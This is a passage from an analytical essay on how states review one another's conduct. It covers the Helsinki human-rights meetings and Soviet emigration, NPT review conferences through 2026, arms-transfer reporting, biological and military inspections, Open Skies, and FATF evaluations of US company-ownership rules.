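Soviet dissidents saw possibilities in the Act that many American politicians had missed. Two weeks after the signing, dissidents and Jewish activists in Moscow urged a visiting congresswoman, Millicent Fenwick, to press for the Act's implementation. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect evidence of violations, and activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia then formed similar groups. In June the US Congress created its own monitoring body, the Commission on Security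 and Cooperation in Europe, often called the Helsinki Commission. Its report on the first follow-up meeting, *The Belgrade Followup Meeting to the Conference on Security and Cooperation* (1978), attributes the commission's creation partly to Fenwick's conversations. These events fit the boomerang model, in which activists ignored by their own government find allies abroad.

### Belgrade, 1977–78

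The first follow-up meeting took place mostly behind closed doors. The US delegation, led by the former Supreme Court justice Arthur Goldberg, named six people the Soviet authorities had arrested, including Orlov and the Jewish activist Anatoly Shcharansky. Soviet delegates objected that even mentioning such cases interfered in their internal affairs. They later accused Western countries of racism and economic injustice.

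The US commission argued that by making these accusations, Soviet delegates had accepted that a state's human rights record was a proper subject for discussion. This is plausible, but the commission had helped run the American side and wanted to show that the meetings had achieved something. Delegates can also make counter-accusations simply to change the subject.

In a brief closing document, governments acknowledged difficulties in carrying out the Final Act but condemned nobody. They recorded that they had not agreed on new proposals (CSCE, 1978) and set the next meeting for Madrid in 1980.

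The Soviet government made some concessions around the time of the meeting. Jewish emigration rose from an average of about 1,150 people a month in 1976 to about 1,800 a month during the meeting. Officials said they would cut the price of an exit visa to 200 rubles, half what it had been at the end of 1975, and gave several well-known activists permission to leave. Yet by May 1978 the authorities were holding 17 of the 55 members of the Helsinki groups. That month a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile.

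According to a confidential NATO report, governments across the Soviet bloc followed the same pattern, making small concessions in the last weeks of the meeting while renewing repression, especially in the Soviet Union. Romania let noticeably more Jews leave for Israel in the autumn of 1977, when the meeting opened, but over the year to March 1978 it let 1,470 fewer leave than in the year before. Governments could time their concessions for the meeting without changing their policy.

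### Madrid, 1980–83

The second meeting opened in November 1980, almost a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By then the Soviet police had begun systematically searching, arresting and trying human rights campaigners, according to a British government report in Hansard (1980). Delegates first argued over the agenda. Christianity Today's *Religious Oppression Gets Airing at Helsinki Review Conference* reported that opponents of a long human rights review dismissed it as "sterile demagogy" and wanted to concentrate on military matters. The delegates compromised on a six-week review, during which Britain and many other countries forcefully criticised the Soviet record.

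The Madrid meeting lasted almost three years. Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, and Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in the meeting's closing days. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983) claimed only that the meeting had focused international attention on Soviet violations.

Even so, the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Madrid Meeting* (1983) was more substantial than the one from Belgrade. Western governments got firmer promises on family contacts and further meetings of experts on human rights. The Soviet Union got a conference on military confidence-building in Stockholm, which produced an agreement on inspections in 1986.

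Soviet conduct worsened during the talks. Jewish emigration fell from about 21,500 in 1980 to 2,700 in 1982. The authorities had jailed every member of the Ukrainian Helsinki Group by 1981, and the Moscow group disbanded soon afterwards. Malcolm Rifkind, a British minister, later told Parliament there was no evidence that the Soviet record had changed since Madrid, according to Hansard's *USSR (Human Rights)*.

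### Vienna, 1986–89

Soviet conduct did not improve at once after Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. Britain found no significant improvement in the first half of 1986, according to Hansard (1986). In a September statement archived online by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe (2016), an American official complained that the Soviet Union still held Orlov and that Jewish, German and Armenian emigration was at "rock bottom". The Soviet government released Orlov that autumn in a deal with Washington that also involved an arrested American journalist and a Soviet spy.

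The third follow-up meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986. According to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Vienna Review Meeting of the CSCE* (1986), Soviet delegates heard the most concentrated criticism since 1975, but for the first time they responded with gestures and promises meant to soften it. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed a human rights conference in Moscow.

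The proposal gave Western governments leverage because they could withhold their agreement to the conference. *The Clash between Moscow and the Human Dimension of the CSCE* (Zagorski 2006) describes the negotiations from the Soviet side, drawing partly on a journal Zagorski kept at the time. The United States, Britain and Canada agreed to the conference only a few days before the Vienna meeting ended, on the condition that the Soviet Union release all political prisoners, approve the emigration applications it had refused in earlier years, write its new policy into law, and let independent groups attend.

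In the closing document of January 1989, all 35 states accepted a procedure for governments to question each other about individual cases. They scheduled human rights conferences in Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991. They also agreed to reconsider long-refused exit applications within six months and to publish their rules on travel within a year. Separately, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, agreed to negotiate limits on their conventional forces.

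The Soviet Union met the first deadline. It reconsidered 1,855 refused applications and approved 1,556 of them, or 84%. Total emigration rose from 108,000 in 1988 to 230,000 in 1989. About 159,000 of the 1989 emigrants were not Jewish, and many of these were ethnic Germans. The authorities had also released a significant number of political prisoners in early 1987 (Hansard, 1987) and stopped jamming Western radio stations in stages during 1987 and 1988.

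The Soviet authorities did less well on other promises. They failed to publish the travel rules on time, and Parliament did not pass a new emigration law until May 1991, to take effect in 1993. The Ministry of Defence and the ministries responsible for the arms industry strongly opposed a clause that set a five-year limit on how long the state could stop people from leaving because they knew secrets. This fits the argument from security, since a missile engineer who left might help a rival, while a music teacher's departure by then did the state little harm.

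### What the emigration figures show

Emigration is the easiest part of the record to count over time. The figures below are rounded. Those up to 1982 combine emigrants to Israel and the United States, and come from Tolts (2021), in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. The later figures come from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, as reported by the news agency JTA in *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* and *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 as More Go to Israel*.

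| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---:|---|
| 1973 | 34,800 | – |
| 1974 | 20,600 | – |
| 1975 | 13,200 | US trade restrictions become law; Final Act |
| 1976 | 14,300 | First Helsinki groups |
| 1977 | 16,800 | Belgrade meeting opens |
| 1978 | 28,900 | Belgrade meeting ends |
| 1979 | 51,400 | Arms treaty signed in June; Afghanistan invaded in December |
| 1980 | 21,500 | Madrid meeting opens |
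| 1981 | 9,500 | Martial law in Poland |
| 1982 | 2,700 | Madrid meeting continues |
| 1984 | 900 | – |
| 1985 | 1,100 | Gorbachev takes power |
| 1986 | 900 | Vienna meeting opens |
| 1987 | 8,200 | US–Soviet missile treaty |
| 1988 | 19,000 | Vienna meeting continues |
| 1989 | 71,200 | Vienna meeting ends |

Emigration rose during the Belgrade and Vienna meetings but collapsed during Madrid, so criticism at the meetings was not enough on its own to open the borders. Emigration also reached its 1970s peak in 1979, when no follow-up meeting was in session. The meetings may still have mattered, but only in combination with something missing in the early 1980s.

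### The argument that the process mattered

Three books make the main case for the Helsinki process. Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Final Act gave opponents of communist rule a common platform and contributed directly to its end. According to a review by Bloed (2012), Sarah Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) gives human rights advocacy an important role. Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018) puts more weight on the diplomacy of 1975, in which Western negotiators got their ideas about legitimate government into a settlement that Soviet leaders badly wanted. Together, the books suggest a causal chain with three main links.

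The monitoring groups were the first link. Foreign diplomats could not investigate Soviet prisons, but prisoners' families and friends could pass on names, dates and charges. A Soviet delegate could easily dismiss a general complaint about repression, but had more trouble explaining why a particular physicist was in a labour camp for writing reports about an agreement the Soviet government had published.

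Western governments then used this evidence to make demands. At Belgrade they mostly read out names, but by Vienna they were refusing to agree to things the Soviet Union wanted until it released people on their lists. In April 1989 Richard Schifter, a US assistant secretary of state, took two lists to Moscow, one of 50 political prisoners and one of 680 people who had been refused permission to leave the country. Shortly before he arrived, the Soviet Foreign Ministry had counted 22 political prisoners and the KGB, the security service, had counted four. Foreign Ministry officials privately admitted that Schifter's list of 50 was accurate.

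Soviet reformers used the commitments against their opponents at home. On 24 January 1989 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, approved a statement telling ministries to carry out the Vienna agreements immediately. Within hours someone had removed that instruction from the version for the evening television news, and Shevardnadze had to intervene to restore it.

The instruction proved useful that May, when Soviet activists asked to attend events alongside the Paris conference. Rudolf Kuznetsov, an Interior Ministry official, refused because Soviet law required a private invitation from abroad. The diplomats cited the January resolution, and after a long argument Kuznetsov said he could approve the trips if the party's Central Committee authorised them. The committee did, but only a few activists reached Paris, including Ludmilla Alexeeva, who later led the Moscow Helsinki Group.

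The reformers also lost arguments. In April 1989, while Gorbachev and Shevardnadze were in London, other Politburo members approved a new criminal offence of defaming the state. It threatened to replace the laws on anti-Soviet propaganda that the government was repealing. Gorbachev accepted it when he returned.

### Other explanations

Economic decline is the most familiar alternative explanation. By the mid-1980s the Soviet economy was struggling to support its military spending, and Soviet leaders needed calmer relations with the West, along with Western credit and technology. Bencsik (2025) similarly argues that Eastern European governments could easily suppress the protests that followed Helsinki unless they owed money to the West and needed more loans. On this view, review works on a powerful state when it becomes weaker and its critics gain leverage.

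Economic need can explain why Soviet leaders wanted better relations with the West. To explain why they granted exit visas in return, we also need to know what Western governments were asking for, and the Final Act had helped put emigration and political prisoners on their list of demands.

Gorbachev may also have wanted these reforms for his own reasons. He allowed contested elections in 1989, which went further than anything he had promised at Vienna. Soviet human rights conduct barely improved in his first 18 months, but that is weak evidence against this explanation, since a new leader needs time to replace hostile officials. If he would have freed the prisoners anyway, the meetings gave him arguments and deadlines but were not the main cause of the releases.

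The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became US law in January 1975, denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Soviet leaders wanted both, and complained before the Belgrade meeting that withholding them violated the Final Act. But the law stayed in force while emigration rose to 51,000, fell below 1,000 and rose again to 71,000. Because neither the law nor the text of the Final Act changed, neither can by itself explain these swings. The law could have had more effect when Soviet leaders thought Congress might lift its restrictions, as they would have been more likely to think in 1979 and 1989 than in 1984.

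Arms control fits the timing better. Soviet Jewish emigration was high when the superpowers were signing treaties and low when they were not talking. According to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, the National Conference on Soviet Jewry inferred from the monthly figures that Soviet leaders had decided in the summer of 1979 to cut emigration, months before the invasion of Afghanistan. Many observers instead blamed the fall in 1980 on the quarrel over Afghanistan. Even if the inference is right, relations may already have been getting worse for other reasons.

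### What the records prove

Historians know much more about some links in the chain than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Soviet citizens organised around the Final Act | Documented by the groups and by Western governments at the time |
| Western delegations used the groups' evidence | Documented in Western records, since most sessions had no transcript |
| Moscow made concessions to win the 1991 conference | Described by Zagorski; a Politburo resolution confirms the importance it gave the conference |
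| Reformers cited Helsinki commitments against other officials | Recorded in Zagorski's journal |
| Criticism before 1985 persuaded Gorbachev's circle to change course | Mostly inferred from the order of events |
| The process helped bring down communism | Inferred, and still disputed |

The historian Yuliya von Saal has made the fullest use of Soviet archives. In *The Helsinki process and the disintegration of the Soviet Union* (2014), she found that before Gorbachev the Helsinki process was mainly a forum for propaganda, while the state repressed the dissidents who took it seriously. She traces the later amnesty for prisoners and the changes in emigration and information policy to Helsinki commitments, but treats the process as one of several causes of the Soviet collapse.

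Zagorski's journal is good evidence of what officials said to each other, although an official who cites an international commitment may be using it to support something he already wanted. In *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, Badalassi and Snyder write that many historians accept that the process influenced the end of the Cold War, but they acknowledge dissenters. Hechenblaikner and Brait write that few researchers have studied the late 1980s from the original documents, because governments kept many of them closed.

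### Why this case was unusual

Soviet leaders wanted things that only the other participants could give them. In 1975 they wanted acceptance of Europe's borders, and in the late 1980s they wanted talks on conventional weapons and a conference in Moscow that would show the world their reforms were real. The consensus rule let their critics withhold agreement without losing much, so they did not have to threaten to cut aid or trade. The 1989 article *Advancing the Helsinki Process* described the Moscow conference as a lever for this reason. Zagorski writes that Soviet enthusiasm for the process faded after the conference.

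The participants also negotiated over weapons, trade and human rights in the same forum. At Vienna, Western governments could agree to the Moscow conference if the Soviet Union let people emigrate. At the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), a government that asks China to free a prisoner has nothing to offer in return. Such bargaining has risks, since a government that badly wants an arms agreement may stop pressing for prisoners' release.

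Frequent meetings made promises easier to check. The three conferences after Vienna took place within about two and a half years, so Soviet diplomats knew they would soon have to explain any promise they had not kept. Just before the second conference, the International Helsinki Federation, an independent monitoring group, held hearings in Moscow. It found distinct progress under Gorbachev, but people were still being imprisoned for political reasons and still faced barriers to emigration, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

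Local monitors had made this scrutiny possible, and they suffered greatly for it. They had no protection when the Soviet government stopped caring what the West thought, as it largely did between 1980 and 1985. Their reports survived because the monitors had sent them abroad before being arrested. For years, Western delegations kept raising the names of monitors held in labour camps.

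## Review of arms and nuclear security

Governments also review one another's weapons and military activity directly. They criticise each other at treaty conferences, publish reports, invite foreign experts to look around, and in a few cases have accepted inspectors they had no right to turn away. These methods differ in how much the critics can see and in what a state loses by refusing.

### Disarmament promises without inspectors

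Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and they promise to pursue disarmament. International inspectors check the nuclear sites of the states without weapons, but the treaty gives nobody the right to inspect the arsenals of the five. The treaty's 191 members meet every five years to review how well they have kept their promises. They adopt conclusions by consensus, so any state can block a finding against itself.

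At the 2000 NPT Review Conference, other governments criticised the five nuclear-weapon states for moving slowly, and especially the United States for not ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty. The five then agreed to 13 steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document*, this was the strongest language on disarmament that the members had ever accepted. Progress on some of the steps has since been poor.

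| Undertaking in 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bring the test ban treaty into force | The United States and China never ratified it; Russia did in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences | The United States left it in 2002 |
| Bring the START II treaty into force and conclude START III | Neither happened; a later treaty, New START, expired in February 2026 |
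| Be more open about nuclear forces | Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021, and France announced the same in 2026 |
| Give nuclear weapons a smaller role | States increasingly rely on them |

The last two rows draw on *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that tracks arsenals. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total had fallen almost every year since the Cold War, but mainly because Russia and the United States were dismantling warheads they had already retired. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number of usable warheads at about 130 more than a year earlier. All five powers are modernising their weapons.

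The five did better on another step, a moratorium on nuclear test explosions, although the United States accuses China of a prohibited test in 2020. But all five had stopped testing by 1996, so following this step mostly meant continuing what they were already doing.

At the next conference, in 2005, the United States wanted to avoid any discussion of the 13 steps, according to Arms Control Today's *Divisions Foil NPT Review Conference* (2005). Delegates spent most of the first three weeks arguing about procedure. A European official later told the magazine that countries that no longer accepted all of the 2000 document undermined the value of any final document. Evidently, a state could accept recommendations at one review and then refuse to let the next review examine what it had done about them.

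In 2010, with a US government more favourable to disarmament, the members agreed on a plan of 64 actions. *2010 NPT Review Conference 64-point Action Plan*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), records that, in the third action, the five nuclear-weapon states repeated their undertaking to eliminate their arsenals. But the consensus covered only the plan. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), the part of the document that reviewed past conduct reflected the views of the conference president, because the members could not agree on it.

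Nobody had a formal mandate to monitor the NPT Action Plan, so a group that campaigns for disarmament did it. In *The NPT Action Plan*, Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson (2015) found definite progress on five of the 22 disarmament actions, limited progress on six and none on 11, compared with definite progress on 12 of the 23 actions meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. These ratings may reflect the group's position on disarmament, and many of the actions were too vague to measure. The group also acknowledged that the actions against the spread of weapons mostly asked states to "stay the course", so the comparison exaggerates how much more willing states were to act on them.

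### How the 2026 conference ended

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russia was occupying. In 2026 the main dispute was over Iran, which US and Israeli forces had been bombing that spring, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

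*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted that the conference document include a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that negotiators had removed a condemnation of the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided that consensus was impossible and never put the document forward.

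Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. If he is right, the failure to adopt final documents is weak evidence that the five cannot tolerate criticism of their arsenals. The negotiations over the text are better evidence, because the five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, though they disagreed about much else. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), by the last draft negotiators had cut references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals. If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the members would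 still have adopted a document that required little of the five.

The other members did win one argument. The United States tried to remove support for the test ban treaty, but most states wanted to keep it, and it stayed in the final draft.

The draft would also have brought the conferences closer to peer review. At the next one, in 2031, governments would have discussed the five powers' national reports with them in person. On the last day the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on improving the review process by adopting them separately. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected to taking one part out of the package, and the proposal failed.

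At the Helsinki meetings the consensus rule helped the critics, because the Soviet Union wanted things that needed their consent. The nuclear powers want much less from an NPT document. In June 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it did not regard the lack of a document as a tragedy, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other members could threaten to leave the treaty, but they would lose its protection against nuclear-armed neighbours.

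### Publishing arms sales

Governments disclose more when they choose what to report. The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 to give early warning of dangerous build-ups. Reporting is voluntary, but the UN asks every member to submit a yearly list of its imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships.

*Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman, 2019) found that the number of reporting states peaked at 124 in 2001 and fell below 50 for 2016 and 2017. The number has partly recovered, to 71 in 2024 and 75 in 2025, according to *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), a circular from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

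Great powers have taken part more reliably than weak states. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council reported for 2017, as did four of the other five largest exporters. Only one of the 54 African states and one of the 15 in the Middle East did. This is the opposite of what the argument from power would lead us to expect, at least for participation, which is the first step in giving a review force.

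Security concerns explain the pattern better. A reported sale reveals more about the buyer's forces than the seller's, and only three of the ten largest importers reported for 2017. States in tense regions were especially likely not to report. The UN also invites governments to report the weapons they hold and those they buy from domestic factories, but it treats this as additional information. A rival would learn much more about a great power from these reports than from its reported sales.

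Few governments use the reports to check each other. Wezeman compared 300 entries from exporters with what the buyers had reported, and only 20 matched. In 141 cases the buyer had reported nothing comparable. Some reports were also vague. In the late 1990s Russia was the only one of 26 participating exporters that did not name the types of weapon it had sold, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

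China stopped reporting to the register in 1998 because the United States was listing its arms sales to Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. Deen (1998), in *United Nations*, reported that China would not return until Washington left Taiwan off the list. In 2006 a group of experts, including a US official, recommended that the register cover only trade between UN members, which would exclude Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *Global Arms Exports Continued Upswing in 2005* describes the change as an attempt to bring China back. The United States accepted it but planned to go on publishing the Taiwan sales elsewhere. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has reported every year since 2007.

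China's boycott therefore worked. The other governments wanted a complete register more than China wanted to belong to it, so they changed the rules. The dispute was about Taiwan's status, since the world already knew about the sales, and China was willing to report its own trade once it had won. Governments can refuse to report on security matters for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

### Visits by invitation

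The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

France proposed peer review as a more modest way to build confidence and hosted the first exercise in Paris in December 2013. Experts from other governments examined how France applied the Biological Weapons Convention, including its laws and its controls on dangerous microbes. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another in 2015, and Germany showed foreign experts a military laboratory in Munich in 2016. France was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among these early hosts. The visitors to Paris could judge whether French rules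 were sound, but a host that chooses what to show cannot prove that it is hiding nothing. France did not claim that the exercise amounted to verification.

Inviting foreign experts to visit a facility may fail to convince a rival. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to a laboratory in Tbilisi after Russia had accused the United States of developing biological weapons there. Russia declined the invitation and kept making the accusation.

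In 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States, all permanent members of the UN Security Council, agreed to a more demanding form of review in which they would visit each other's biological sites, beginning with non-military ones. The agreement followed President Boris Yeltsin's admission that the Soviet Union had run a large biological weapons programme. Visits took place in all three countries in 1993 and 1994. The governments then failed to agree on terms for visiting military sites, and Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed to the visitors.

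Peer review has gone further in nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Since 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent teams of foreign experts to states that ask for advice. The teams compare the state's laws and the protection of selected sites with international guidance, then give their recommendations to the government, which decides whether to publish them.

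By 2017, every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia had hosted a mission. Britain and France did so in 2011, the United States in 2013 and China in 2017. Britain let the experts examine Sellafield, its largest civilian nuclear site. The US mission studied American regulations and one research reactor in Maryland. A state risks little by accepting such a visit because it chooses the sites, keeps the findings and shares the goal of stopping terrorists from stealing uranium.

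The missions do not examine nuclear weapons sites, although most of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material is in military hands. The US mission did not visit the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium for weapons, even though three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, had cut through its fences the year before. Confidentiality makes governments willing to invite the experts, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether those governments follow the advice. If a host ignores the advice, the only automatic consequence is that a follow-up mission may notice, and follow-up missions happen only at the host's request.

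### Inspections that the host could not refuse

The conference that the Soviet Union had obtained at the Madrid meeting opened in Stockholm in 1984, with the same 35 states. Western governments wanted to make it harder to disguise a surprise attack as an exercise. In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, the participants agreed to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days in advance, and to invite observers to exercises of more than 17,000 troops.

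If a state doubted that another was keeping to these rules, it could demand an inspection. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They could stay for 48 hours, travel by land and air, and use their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The host could not refuse an inspection unless it had already accepted three that year. It could keep the inspectors out of military installations, other restricted places, and its ships and vehicles. These restrictions let inspectors count tanks in a field without learning how the tanks worked, which eased the trade-off between transparency and security.

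In August 1987 four American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk and found that it matched what Moscow had announced. Within weeks, British inspectors went to East Germany and Soviet inspectors went to Turkey. The early inspections went smoothly and soon became routine.

Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspection for decades, calling it legalised espionage. Reciprocity helps to explain why Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it, since Soviet officers could inspect NATO exercises too. However, the terms favoured the United States, because the inspection zone ran from the Atlantic to the Urals and so included the most heavily populated part of the Soviet Union but no American territory. Western governments had offered inspections on much the same basis before Gorbachev took power, so reciprocity alone was not enough to secure Soviet agreement.

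Gorbachev also had his own reasons for the concession. He needed arms agreements to cut military spending, and Western governments would not trust Soviet promises they could not check. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 had shown how much damage secrecy could do. His military chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, announced the concession in Stockholm that August, which probably made it harder for other officers to oppose. The Soviet Union also got a renewed pledge against the use of force, which it had long sought.

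At a review conference in Geneva in September 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but no inspector would check the reports. The Soviet Union submitted its reports while thousands of its scientists and technicians were secretly developing biological weapons. The United States had accused it of breaking the convention since 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989.

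The same government accepted inspection of its army while it lied in its biological reports. The leader, the period and the country's power were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference. Inspectors' access probably explains part of it, because they could catch a false statement about an exercise within two days. But an honest report on the laboratories would also have exposed a crime and ended a weapons programme, whereas reporting an exercise truthfully revealed only legal troop manoeuvres. The Soviet Union might well have refused laboratory inspections even in exchange for the same access to American sites.

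### The Vienna Document and Open Skies

The participants built on the Stockholm Document in the Vienna Document of 1990, which they last revised in 2011. They added a yearly exchange of data on their forces and visits to check it, and lowered the threshold for announcing an exercise to 9,000 troops. They also created a procedure for demanding an explanation of unusual military activity.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, the members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact agreed to let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory and photograph military sites. This time the United States opened its own territory too. A crew from the observed state could join the flight, the treaty limited how much detail the cameras could record, and any member could buy the pictures. The treaty took effect in 2002, and its members have flown more than 1,500 missions.

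Russia found ways to limit what others saw. The Vienna Document does not require advance notice of exercises that also surprise the troops taking part, so Russia could hold these unannounced. It said its 2017 Zapad exercise with Belarus involved 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have required it to invite observers. NATO governments believed the real number was much higher. Under the Open Skies Treaty, Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and along part of its border with Georgia. The United States retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska.

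The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Its satellites could supply much of what the treaty's observation flights did, so it lost less by leaving than most of its allies would have. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia, and Moscow feared that they would pass their pictures to Washington. It asked them to promise not to, did not get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021. The remaining members, including Britain and France, kept the treaty in force.

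A few weeks later, with Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Latvia asked to inspect two Russian regions under the Vienna Document. Russia turned the inspectors away, citing the pandemic. Ukraine demanded an explanation of the build-up and got no satisfactory answer before the invasion. Russia has since stopped supplying yearly data on its forces, so inspections there, once the document's most demanding form of review, have lapsed, although the document has not expired.

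Russia had more to lose by refusing inspectors than by staying away from an IAEA mission or blocking an NPT document, because refusal gave the other members grounds to refuse Russian inspectors in return. That risk was enough to keep inspections going for more than 30 years, while Russia wanted to watch NATO's forces and had less to hide. It was no longer enough once Russia was preparing a war, the danger the inspections were meant to reveal.

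## Financial crime evaluations of the United States and China

Russia could turn arms inspectors away once it no longer valued inspecting its rivals. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies on a different penalty, imposed mainly by banks. It grades great powers and small states against the same standards, and many of the topics it covers, such as company registration, have little to do with defence.

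### How a listing hurts

FATF does not tell banks to stop doing business in the countries it puts on its grey list. National Law Review points out that US banks need not apply extra checks to every customer linked to a grey-listed country. But banks have good reason to be careful. ABC Color reports that TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in US penalties after it processed more than $400 million for a money laundering network.

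Banks may therefore ask customers in a listed country for more documents, delay their payments or charge them more. Some banks close the correspondent accounts that the country's banks use to make payments abroad. Local firms then find it harder to trade and borrow. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Julia Morse's book on the lists, writes that local banks then press their government to satisfy FATF, as they did in Thailand and the Philippines.

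*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 1.3–2.6% of its quarterly output. If a country produces $25 billion in a quarter, inflows fall by $325–650 million. Only 40–70% of the loss reverses when the country leaves the list. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) had estimated a loss of 7.6% of output, or $1.9 billion in this example. The estimates may differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of publishing the list from earlier reactions to the evaluation. Several older studies found small effects or none.

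### Whether the threat reaches the issuer of the dollar

These estimates provide little evidence about the United States, which FATF has never listed. Kida and Paetzold studied mostly emerging and developing countries and left out China, partly because of its size. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

A foreign bank can drop its customers in a small listed country at little cost. If it closed its accounts in New York, it would lose its main way to pay in dollars, and its own customers would leave. If the United States were listed, banks would probably do more paperwork, but few would leave the country.

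Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2026) argues that the US government also has a reason to cooperate because it worries about other countries moving away from the dollar. That concern could matter over decades, but a president who wants to cut paperwork for businesses this year has little reason to weigh it heavily.

FATF would also have to agree to the listing, and because its members decide by consensus, the United States and a few allies could probably block it. The European Union came closer to listing American territory in 2019, when the European Commission put Puerto Rico, Guam and two other US territories on its own list of risky jurisdictions. The US Treasury objected, as did Saudi Arabia, which was also on the list, and the EU's member states rejected the list. RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* cites the rejection as a sign of how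 much politics affects such lists.

The United States has less control over how FATF treats other countries. Zerden reports Morse's finding that at least eighteen official US allies have been on the grey list. FDD Action (2025), a Washington advocacy group, claimed in October 2025 that the Treasury's positions often shape FATF's decisions, and called for South Africa to stay on the list. FATF removed South Africa that month. The removal is weak evidence of limited American influence, because the Treasury may not have opposed it.

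### American company ownership rules

FATF's main complaint about the United States concerns beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. A drug trafficker can set up a company in a US state, open an account in its name and buy a house without his name appearing on any state record. FATF gave the United States its lowest grade on this subject in both 2006 and 2016.

FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) was favourable overall. It rated the United States high or substantial on eight of the 11 outcomes and low only on beneficial ownership. The country won more than 1,200 money laundering convictions a year. A Treasury official acknowledged that there was "more work to do", according to American Banker's *Here's What's Wrong with U.S. Anti-Laundering System, FATF Says*.

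FATF expects countries to fix most gaps in their laws within three years, but the United States took more than seven. In 2018 it began requiring banks to identify the owners of companies that opened accounts. FATF raised a related grade in 2020, which ABA Banking Journal's *FATF Upgrades Assessment of U.S. Regarding Beneficial Ownership Framework* (2020) presented as a significant development for banks. But the grade for company ownership itself stayed at non-compliant.

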